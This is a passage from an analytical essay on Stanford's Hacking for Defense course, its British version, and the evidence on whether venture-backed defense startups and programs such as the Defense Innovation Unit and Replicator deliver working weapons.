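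Walls doubted the remedy. He said that a draft, at least ideally, gives every citizen a stake in whether the country goes to war, while Hacking for Defense was closer to war profiteering. He was right that the two are different. If conscription restrains governments, it does so because voters' children may die. The course puts no student at risk, and by the program's count it has had almost 4,000 participants in ten years, too few to change how a country of more than 300 million decides on war. It could still produce some graduates who know the military well enough to question it, but that is a more modest aim than Blank's comparison suggests.

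Blank also told Wired about a survey of the students before and after the class. He said they came mainly for the interesting problems and left saying that their main motive was to help national defense. In his own 2016 account, he was more cautious, saying that a "large percentage" had become more interested in national service. He did not give the percentage or the wording of the questions.

The survey cannot show that the course changed anyone's mind in the way Blank suggests. The students had chosen to apply and the instructors had selected among them, so those enrolled were probably more open to the military than other students. There was also no comparison group. Students who spent the same ten weeks on problems from hospitals or fire departments might have become equally keen on public service, and news events might have moved opinion across the campus. The 25 to 40 applicants Stanford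 turned away (accounts differ on the number) would have made a rough comparison group, and a lottery for places would have produced a better one. The students had also just worked closely with officers and were answering a survey from their own instructors, so they may have known which answers would please.

Blank sees the result as a success, since in 2016 he wanted to create a "21st Century version of Tech ROTC" that would give the Pentagon access to technical talent it had not reached before. Critics see a course that turns curious engineers into willing defense workers as militarization. If the survey is too weak to support Blank's claim, it is also too weak to support theirs. Anecdotal evidence does suggest an effect. Gerardo Rendon Gonzalez, whose team built an app to help Navy SEAL trainers track their candidates, told the Daily that the class had made him more inclined to do defense-related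 work.

### The British course

Britain's Ministry of Defence took an interest in the course in 2017. In 2019 the Common Mission Project's British charity launched Hacking for MoD at King's College London, and 14 British universities planned to offer it to more than 250 postgraduates in 2021. At King's, the module is open to every master's student in the Department of War Studies, according to the college's *Hacking Defence Problems*. These students have already chosen to study war, so the module is less of an intrusion there than it might be in an engineering school.

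Some of the projects also have little to do with autonomous weapons. Common Mission Project UK's *Innovative Students Tackle Helicopter Corrosion for Royal Navy* describes six King's students who interviewed more than 50 people and visited the air station where the Navy keeps the aircraft. The work has a military purpose, since better maintenance keeps military helicopters flying, but it doesn't involve deciding whom to shoot.

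Critics at King's have mostly targeted things other than the Hacking for Defense module. openDemocracy's *Recognising and resisting militarisation; Demilitarise King’s at DSEi* called for an end to "the militarisation of our education" after a London arms fair in 2017, before the module existed. In 2022 critics attacked King's over a 2013 agreement with the Ministry of Defence, as Roar News' *A Look at KCL’s Relationship With the Ministry of Defence* reported. In 2026 students joined a coalition of more than eighty groups against a defense conference the university helps host, according to Roar News' *Protests planned as London Defence Conference returns with King’s as partner*.

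Sandler Clarke (2026), in *Universities That Targeted Pro-Gaza Students Deepen Links to Arms Trade*, comes closest to criticizing the course, which he lists among King's "deep ties" to the ministry and the arms industry. He writes mainly about the Defence Universities Alliance, which 35 institutions joined in 2026 and which the government hopes will supply skilled graduates to the industry. A Campaign Against Arms Trade spokesperson called the alliance "a dangerous escalation in the militarisation of education," but was not referring to Hacking for MoD. Sandler Clarke also reports that King's investigated 26 people over pro-Palestinian protest. King's says it has a duty to look into all complaints and does so fairly. A university that punished dissent to protect its military partners would fit the second half of Ajonye's definition, but the article does not show that the partnerships influenced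 the investigations.

The course's defenders have been more candid about its purpose than Stanford's spokesperson was. *'Hacking' for Ministry of Defence*, a 2026 article in the journal of the London defense think tank Royal United Services Institute, begins by endorsing the government's view that Britain must engage future generations with defense. Its reasons include the need "to fight and win wars" against adversaries such as Russia. Someone who accepts that need will see military purposes in the classroom as a benefit. In his *Editorial* for the same issue, Rowlands (2026) presented the journal's new format for such articles as a place for opinion and invited disagreement.

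The British course also has close ties to business. Alison Hawks chairs the trustees of the charity that runs it and is chief executive of the British arm of BMNT, Newell's consultancy, according to Mishcon de Reya. BMNT advises governments and technology companies on bringing commercial products into defense. The charity therefore introduces students to a market where its chair's company works. Universities should consider this when they decide who sets the problems and teaches the classes, though it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

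### Research money and student opinion

Much of the general case against military work on campus concerns research, which involves far more money. University of California campuses received $5.6 billion between 2005 and 2022 from the Pentagon, several arms companies and Israel's defense ministry, according to The Nation (2026). Ajonye argues that cuts in public funding have pushed British universities toward such sponsors and threatened the independence of their departments. Drawing on Henry Giroux's 2007 book *The University in Chains*, he adds that academics on short contracts are less free to object. He supports this last point indirectly, with evidence that tenured professors were much more likely than others to sign petitions against fossil fuel investment.

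A ten-week course gives a sponsor much less power over a university than a large research contract does. The course funds no laboratory, and at Stanford it relies heavily on volunteers from outside the faculty. Blank also defends public funding of basic science. He and Ajonye want different things from universities, but both would oppose the cuts that leave departments short of money. A department with secure public funds can more easily turn the military down.

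In January 2024, elected students at Stanford's business school rejected a proposed defense technology club. The same students approved a pickleball club. Evan Szablowski, the former Army officer who proposed the defense club, described the vote in The Stanford Daily in *The tragedy of GSB students voting down a defense technology club* (2024). He did not think the students opposed the military. He wrote that money for clubs was limited and that his classmates felt no urgency about defense. The vote is therefore poor evidence of resistance to the military. But it took place eight years after Hacking for Defense began at Stanford, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military has reshaped the campus to its own ends.

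By the following year defense work had become more popular, at least among some students. Marketplace's *More Stanford grads are finding jobs and purpose in defense tech* (2025) discussed a San Francisco Standard report that building military technology was now cool at Stanford. The Stanford Review's *In Defense of Defense Tech* said that students on Fizz, a campus social media app, responded to that report by calling classmates who wanted such jobs "evil." The Review, which supports defense work and praises Hacking for Defense, took the comments as proof that student attitudes had not improved, but comments on an app cannot show how many students feel that way. The Review also blamed administrators for rejecting the business school club, although Szablowski had written that his fellow students voted it down.

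## Whether venture-backed defense startups deliver

Most teams from Blank's Stanford class now form defense companies. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘If you don’t act now, it will be existential’* that venture capitalists put a record $37.9 billion into defense technology in the third quarter of 2026. Critics doubt that this money will buy weapons that work at a reasonable price. They write about investors, technology companies and Pentagon officials rather than about Blank, but they dispute a claim his argument depends on, that private capital can supply the military better than the old system does.

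### What a venture fund needs

A venture fund pools money from pension funds, insurers and other investors, buys stakes in young companies, and tries to sell those stakes within about ten years. In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that this timetable suits weapons badly. She reports that most funds aim to return three to five times the money invested, and that about 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns.

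Suppose a $100 million fund wants to triple its money and owns 10 percent of each company when it is sold. To collect $300 million, it needs companies worth $3 billion in total. The managers usually keep at least 20 percent of the profit. At 20 percent, the fund has to collect $350 million, from companies worth $3.5 billion, for its investors to end up with $300 million.

Even without that fee, if the fund backs 33 companies and follows the 6 percent pattern, two of them must bring in $180 million, so each must be worth about $900 million. A company that makes one good sensor and sells it to the Navy at a modest profit for twenty years is therefore a poor venture investment, even though it is a useful supplier.

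Defense companies have also tended to sell for less than software companies. Schwarz quotes investors' literature that puts the usual price of a software company at 10 or 15 times, and of a defense company at one or two times, apparently meaning multiples of annual sales. Companies worth $3 billion need $200 million in annual revenue at 15 times sales, but $1.5 billion at twice sales. By comparison, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and its military partners committed about $1.7 billion to prototypes over eight years, according to *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

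Recent deals suggest that investors can do better than this. On November 5, 2026, Shield AI, which makes autonomous aircraft and software, announced that it would buy the radar company Echodyne in a deal valued at $5.3 billion. Shield AI's own valuation had risen from $2.7 billion in 2024 to $28.8 billion. Startups that can afford to buy other startups give investors a way to cash out without relying on the old contractors. But these prices reflect the sales buyers expect, and Schwarz complains that venture capital rewards a rising valuation whether or not the product is proven.

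### A slow buyer with few substitutes

Startups typically raise money every 12 to 18 months. Blank's co-author Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped build the Defense Innovation Unit, wrote that most Pentagon contracts took 18 to 24 months to complete. They said no chief executive who needs revenue before the next funding round "can wait for the earth to circle the sun twice." Major weapons take much longer. Osmonbekov cites a July 2026 GAO report that put the average time to deliver a capability at more than 12 years, longer than the life of a typical fund.

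A company that makes attack drones has one main buyer at home and needs government permission to sell abroad, so it has fewer alternatives after a rejection than a company that sells office software. It must also show that its product works in bad weather, under jamming and around live explosives. A failed test may mean months of redesign, during which the company keeps paying its engineers and earns nothing from production, and this gives its managers a reason to promise more than the product can do.

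Defense-innovation advocates accept much of this analysis. Berkenstock and Chung (2025), writing for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, quote Senator Roger Wicker's warning that private capital "will dry up sooner or later" unless the Pentagon starts putting new companies' products into production. The advocates want the Pentagon to change its schedule, but Schwarz thinks this could serve investors at the expense of public oversight.

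Schwarz's main example is the "other transaction agreement," a contract that is generally exempt from federal procurement rules. It spares startups some costly requirements, such as special government accounting systems. It also lets the Pentagon award a production contract without a new competition if companies competed for the prototype contract. An early winner can therefore become the only supplier. Schwarz adds that if the military gives up rights to the software, the supplier could later charge what it likes for updates.

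In 2016, Palantir, a data analysis company, sued the Army for shutting it out of the competition for an intelligence system. A judge ruled for Palantir, which later won the $823 million contract. Schwarz treats the case as an example of investors and their companies forcing the market open. The ruling is also evidence for Blank's view that the Pentagon's rules kept out commercial products.

### Who profits from fear of war

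Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, wrote *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024) for Brown University's Costs of War project. He reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet received about $28 billion in military and intelligence contracts from 2018 to 2022, and that venture firms invested nearly $100 billion in defense startups from 2021 through 2023, 40 percent more than in the previous seven years combined.

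González predicts that the result will be costly products that are "ineffective, unpredictable, and unsafe," because companies used to moving fast and breaking things are working under contracts that are often secret. His figures show that many people have a financial interest in military AI, but they don't measure how well the products work. The $28 billion also went to three of the world's largest companies, which don't need venture capital and can survive a failed weapon.

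Schwarz explains how talk of a Chinese threat could help investors. The National Security Commission on AI, which former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, mentioned China 604 times in its 2021 report and urged faster military purchasing. Schmidt had investments in military companies. Schwarz argues that investors only need war to seem plausible, since that raises orders and valuations, and they can sell their shares before anyone finds out whether war will happen. On this account, investors, like student founders, would profit more reliably from fear of war than from war itself.

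William Hartung, a longtime critic of military spending at the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors restraint, disputes the size of the threat from China. Schwarz cites his 2023 comparison showing that China spends far less on its military than the United States does. That weakens claims of overall Chinese superiority, but it doesn't refute Blank, whose complaint is about what American money buys and how long it takes to arrive. Hartung and the historian Michael Brenes titled their 2024 *New Republic* essay "A.I. won't transform war. It'll only make venture capitalists richer."

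Other critics worry that the technology will change war too much. The Quincy Institute's *How VC is Busting the Military Industrial Complex* (2024) warns that investors' new weapons will create a demand for battlefields to test them on. An essay on Common Dreams predicts either complex systems that fail to perform as advertised or new capabilities that make war "both more likely and more deadly." A drone that crashes supports the prediction of failure and counts somewhat against the prediction of new capabilities, so a critic who holds both objections should say which evidence would change their mind.

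Schwarz's most original claim is that the military is absorbing its suppliers' values. A 2022 Pentagon guide to prototyping recommended that officials "fail fast, fail cheap." In 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, told an investors' conference that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars," although she excluded breaking the law or the Constitution. These quotations are good evidence that the way officials talk has changed. Schwarz has less evidence that the change has affected how soldiers use force, and she grants that the Pentagon might benefit from more agile methods.

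### The record of the Defense Innovation Unit

GAO's review has the best public figures on results. From fiscal years 2016 through 2023, the Defense Innovation Unit made 450 prototype agreements, of which 62, or about 14 percent, led to production. The unit reports 51 percent because it counts projects instead of agreements and leaves out projects without a finished prototype. Counting projects is useful because a project may pay several companies to attempt the same thing, and some of them are bound to lose. The lower figure is more relevant to a startup that signs an agreement.

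Several of the six projects that GAO examined closely produced something the military wanted. U.S. Cyber Command moved three of four prototypes for tracking cyberattacks into production. Three of four prototypes for detecting interference with satellite navigation were supplying data to military operations by November 2024. William Russell, a GAO director, told DefenseScoop (2025) that the unit had shown it could "quickly prototype and deliver innovative commercial technologies."

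The unit aimed to sign agreements within 90 days of receiving a proposal, but it missed that goal 85 percent of the time and took about 172 days on average. Two companies finished prototypes of a small underwater drone in 2019, but one of them did not get a Navy production contract until 2023. Officials told GAO that even when a prototype works, the office that wants it may struggle to find long-term funding. These delays support Blank, since the companies had already submitted their proposals or finished their prototypes.

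GAO's review is a limited test of venture-backed startups. Some of the unit's suppliers are small businesses without venture backing, and a production contract does not prove that a product works in combat. As of September 2024, the unit also had no measurable goals for its newest phase, although its funding had grown from $185 million to $983 million in a year.

### Replicator's missing thousands

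Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous drones and boats within two years. The Pentagon wanted them to be "attritable," or cheap enough to lose. According to DefenseScoop (2025), T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left in early summer 2025, and that thousands more were on contract.

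Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, later presented that estimate as a Congressional Research Service finding that only hundreds of systems had arrived by the deadline. But the service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) attributes the number to one former official and gives no count of its own. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact total is classified. Allen left before the deadline, so more drones may have arrived by August. Still, Pete Hegseth told Congress in June only that the program had "made enormous strides" toward fielding thousands, and no official has published a number that meets the target.

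Allen viewed the same facts more favorably. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reported that he said the program was on track when he left. Supporters also told The Washington Times that Replicator's more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys. But Hicks had promised drones by a date, and it is hard to hold a program to account if it can succeed by changing procurement instead.

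Replicator does not isolate the effect of venture capital either, because it bought underwater drones from Anduril, a venture-backed weapons maker, and attack drones from AeroVironment, which has been publicly traded since 2007. In a history of Replicator from Harvard's Belfer Center, people involved in the program describe how Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to troops. His success suggests that a determined secretary can make the Pentagon move fast without changing who finances its suppliers.

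### Tests and combat

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen uncrewed boats using Anduril's software had stopped responding properly during a Navy exercise that May. It also reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons. That is a fair answer for the Navy exercise, which was meant to find faults, but a weaker one for Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones.

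Skydio, another American drone startup, had a similar experience. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, told the Journal in 2024 that American drones had a reputation in Ukraine for not working as well as other systems. Russian jamming was a large part of the problem, and Skydio designed a new model to resist it. The company learned things from combat that its tests at home had missed, although Ukrainian soldiers had to deal with the failures.

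SpaceX had the strongest success in Ukraine, where its Starlink terminals kept the country's forces connected. SpaceX took venture money, but it was 20 years old by the time Starlink was used in the war, and civilian subscribers helped pay for the service. Its record supports Blank's case for dual-use technology more than it supports the case for young companies whose only customer is an army.

Autonomous aircraft have also made progress. In October 2026, Shield AI's software carried out instructions from the pilot of an F-22 fighter and coordinated several uncrewed aircraft, according to Osmonbekov. The company's chief executive, Gary Steele, expects its own jet to go from conception to first flight in under two years. Osmonbekov compares this with the F-35, which began development in 2001 and first flew as a production aircraft in 2011, though a test aircraft had flown in 2006. After a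 first flight, a jet still needs much more work before a squadron can take it to war.

The 2026 war with Iran tested military AI on a much larger scale. Palantir's Maven system, which officers use to find and choose targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages about one every 86 seconds, although many people may have worked on the targets in parallel or prepared them earlier. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

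Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Palantir's denial and the press account could both be true, because software can process an old record as its designers intended and still help send a missile to a building that has since become a school. If that happened at Minab, the software worked as designed, but the military still needed a slower check on its data.

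Palantir's venture investors earned their return before this evidence was available. The company went public in 2020, more than five years before the Iran war, when the stake of Founders Fund, one of its main venture backers, was worth $1.4 billion.

### Blank's interests and his answer

Blank had a financial connection to this industry in August 2023, when Semafor described him as an adviser to Anduril and an investor in the venture fund Shield Capital. It is unclear whether he still has either role. Shah is a managing partner of Shield Capital. The fund welcomed Hegseth's purchasing overhaul on its podcast, in *A New Dawn of Defense Acquisition*.

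Blank may therefore have stood to gain from the changes he recommended. This possible interest is relevant when he praises startups in general or proposes that the Pentagon choose winners. It doesn't make him wrong, and he may have invested because he already believed the argument. His claim about slow purchasing also depends little on his credibility, because GAO reaches a similar conclusion from the government's own records.

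Blank has not replied directly to González, Schwarz or Hartung. He generally argues that the Pentagon's buying system is the obstacle. In November 2025, he wrote that Hegseth's changes implemented every piece of good advice the department had ignored for a decade, and shifted its priority from the cost of a weapon to the speed of delivery. But the U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* still tells the new portfolio executives to deliver "on time and under budget."

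The private equity methods that Blank (2026) describes, such as "pick winners, kill losers," may well cut duplication. They offer less assurance of quality, because a private equity firm can measure success by a company's sale price, while the Pentagon may not learn whether it chose well until a war. In *The Department of War Directory*, Blank (2025) also told startups that their biggest barrier had been not knowing whom to approach, and that his directory would supply that information.

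Blank's doubts about speed have grown more specific during 2026. In *Solving Yesterday's Problems Will Kill You*, he still supports the reforms but expects many of the weapons bought under them to address problems that have already changed. He writes that the Pentagon is spending heavily to develop and deploy defenses against drones, while headquarters staff still write the requirements without seeing how the enemy has adapted since last week.

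He would have small teams live with combat units to look for problems, and a central group check their findings. The military would then field a solution that is about 70 percent right within weeks. After every use, it would record whether the equipment worked, whether soldiers adopted it and how the enemy responded. He writes that "we tend to field systems and declare victory," a criticism that could apply to some official statements about Replicator.

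This proposal would meet part of the critics' objection, because regular results from the field would expose products that sell well but perform badly. It would also cause problems for startups whose valuations depend on promises. But Blank wants the findings shared with other military units and industry, and he does not mention Congress or the public. Outsiders would still depend on officials and companies to tell them which weapons had worked.
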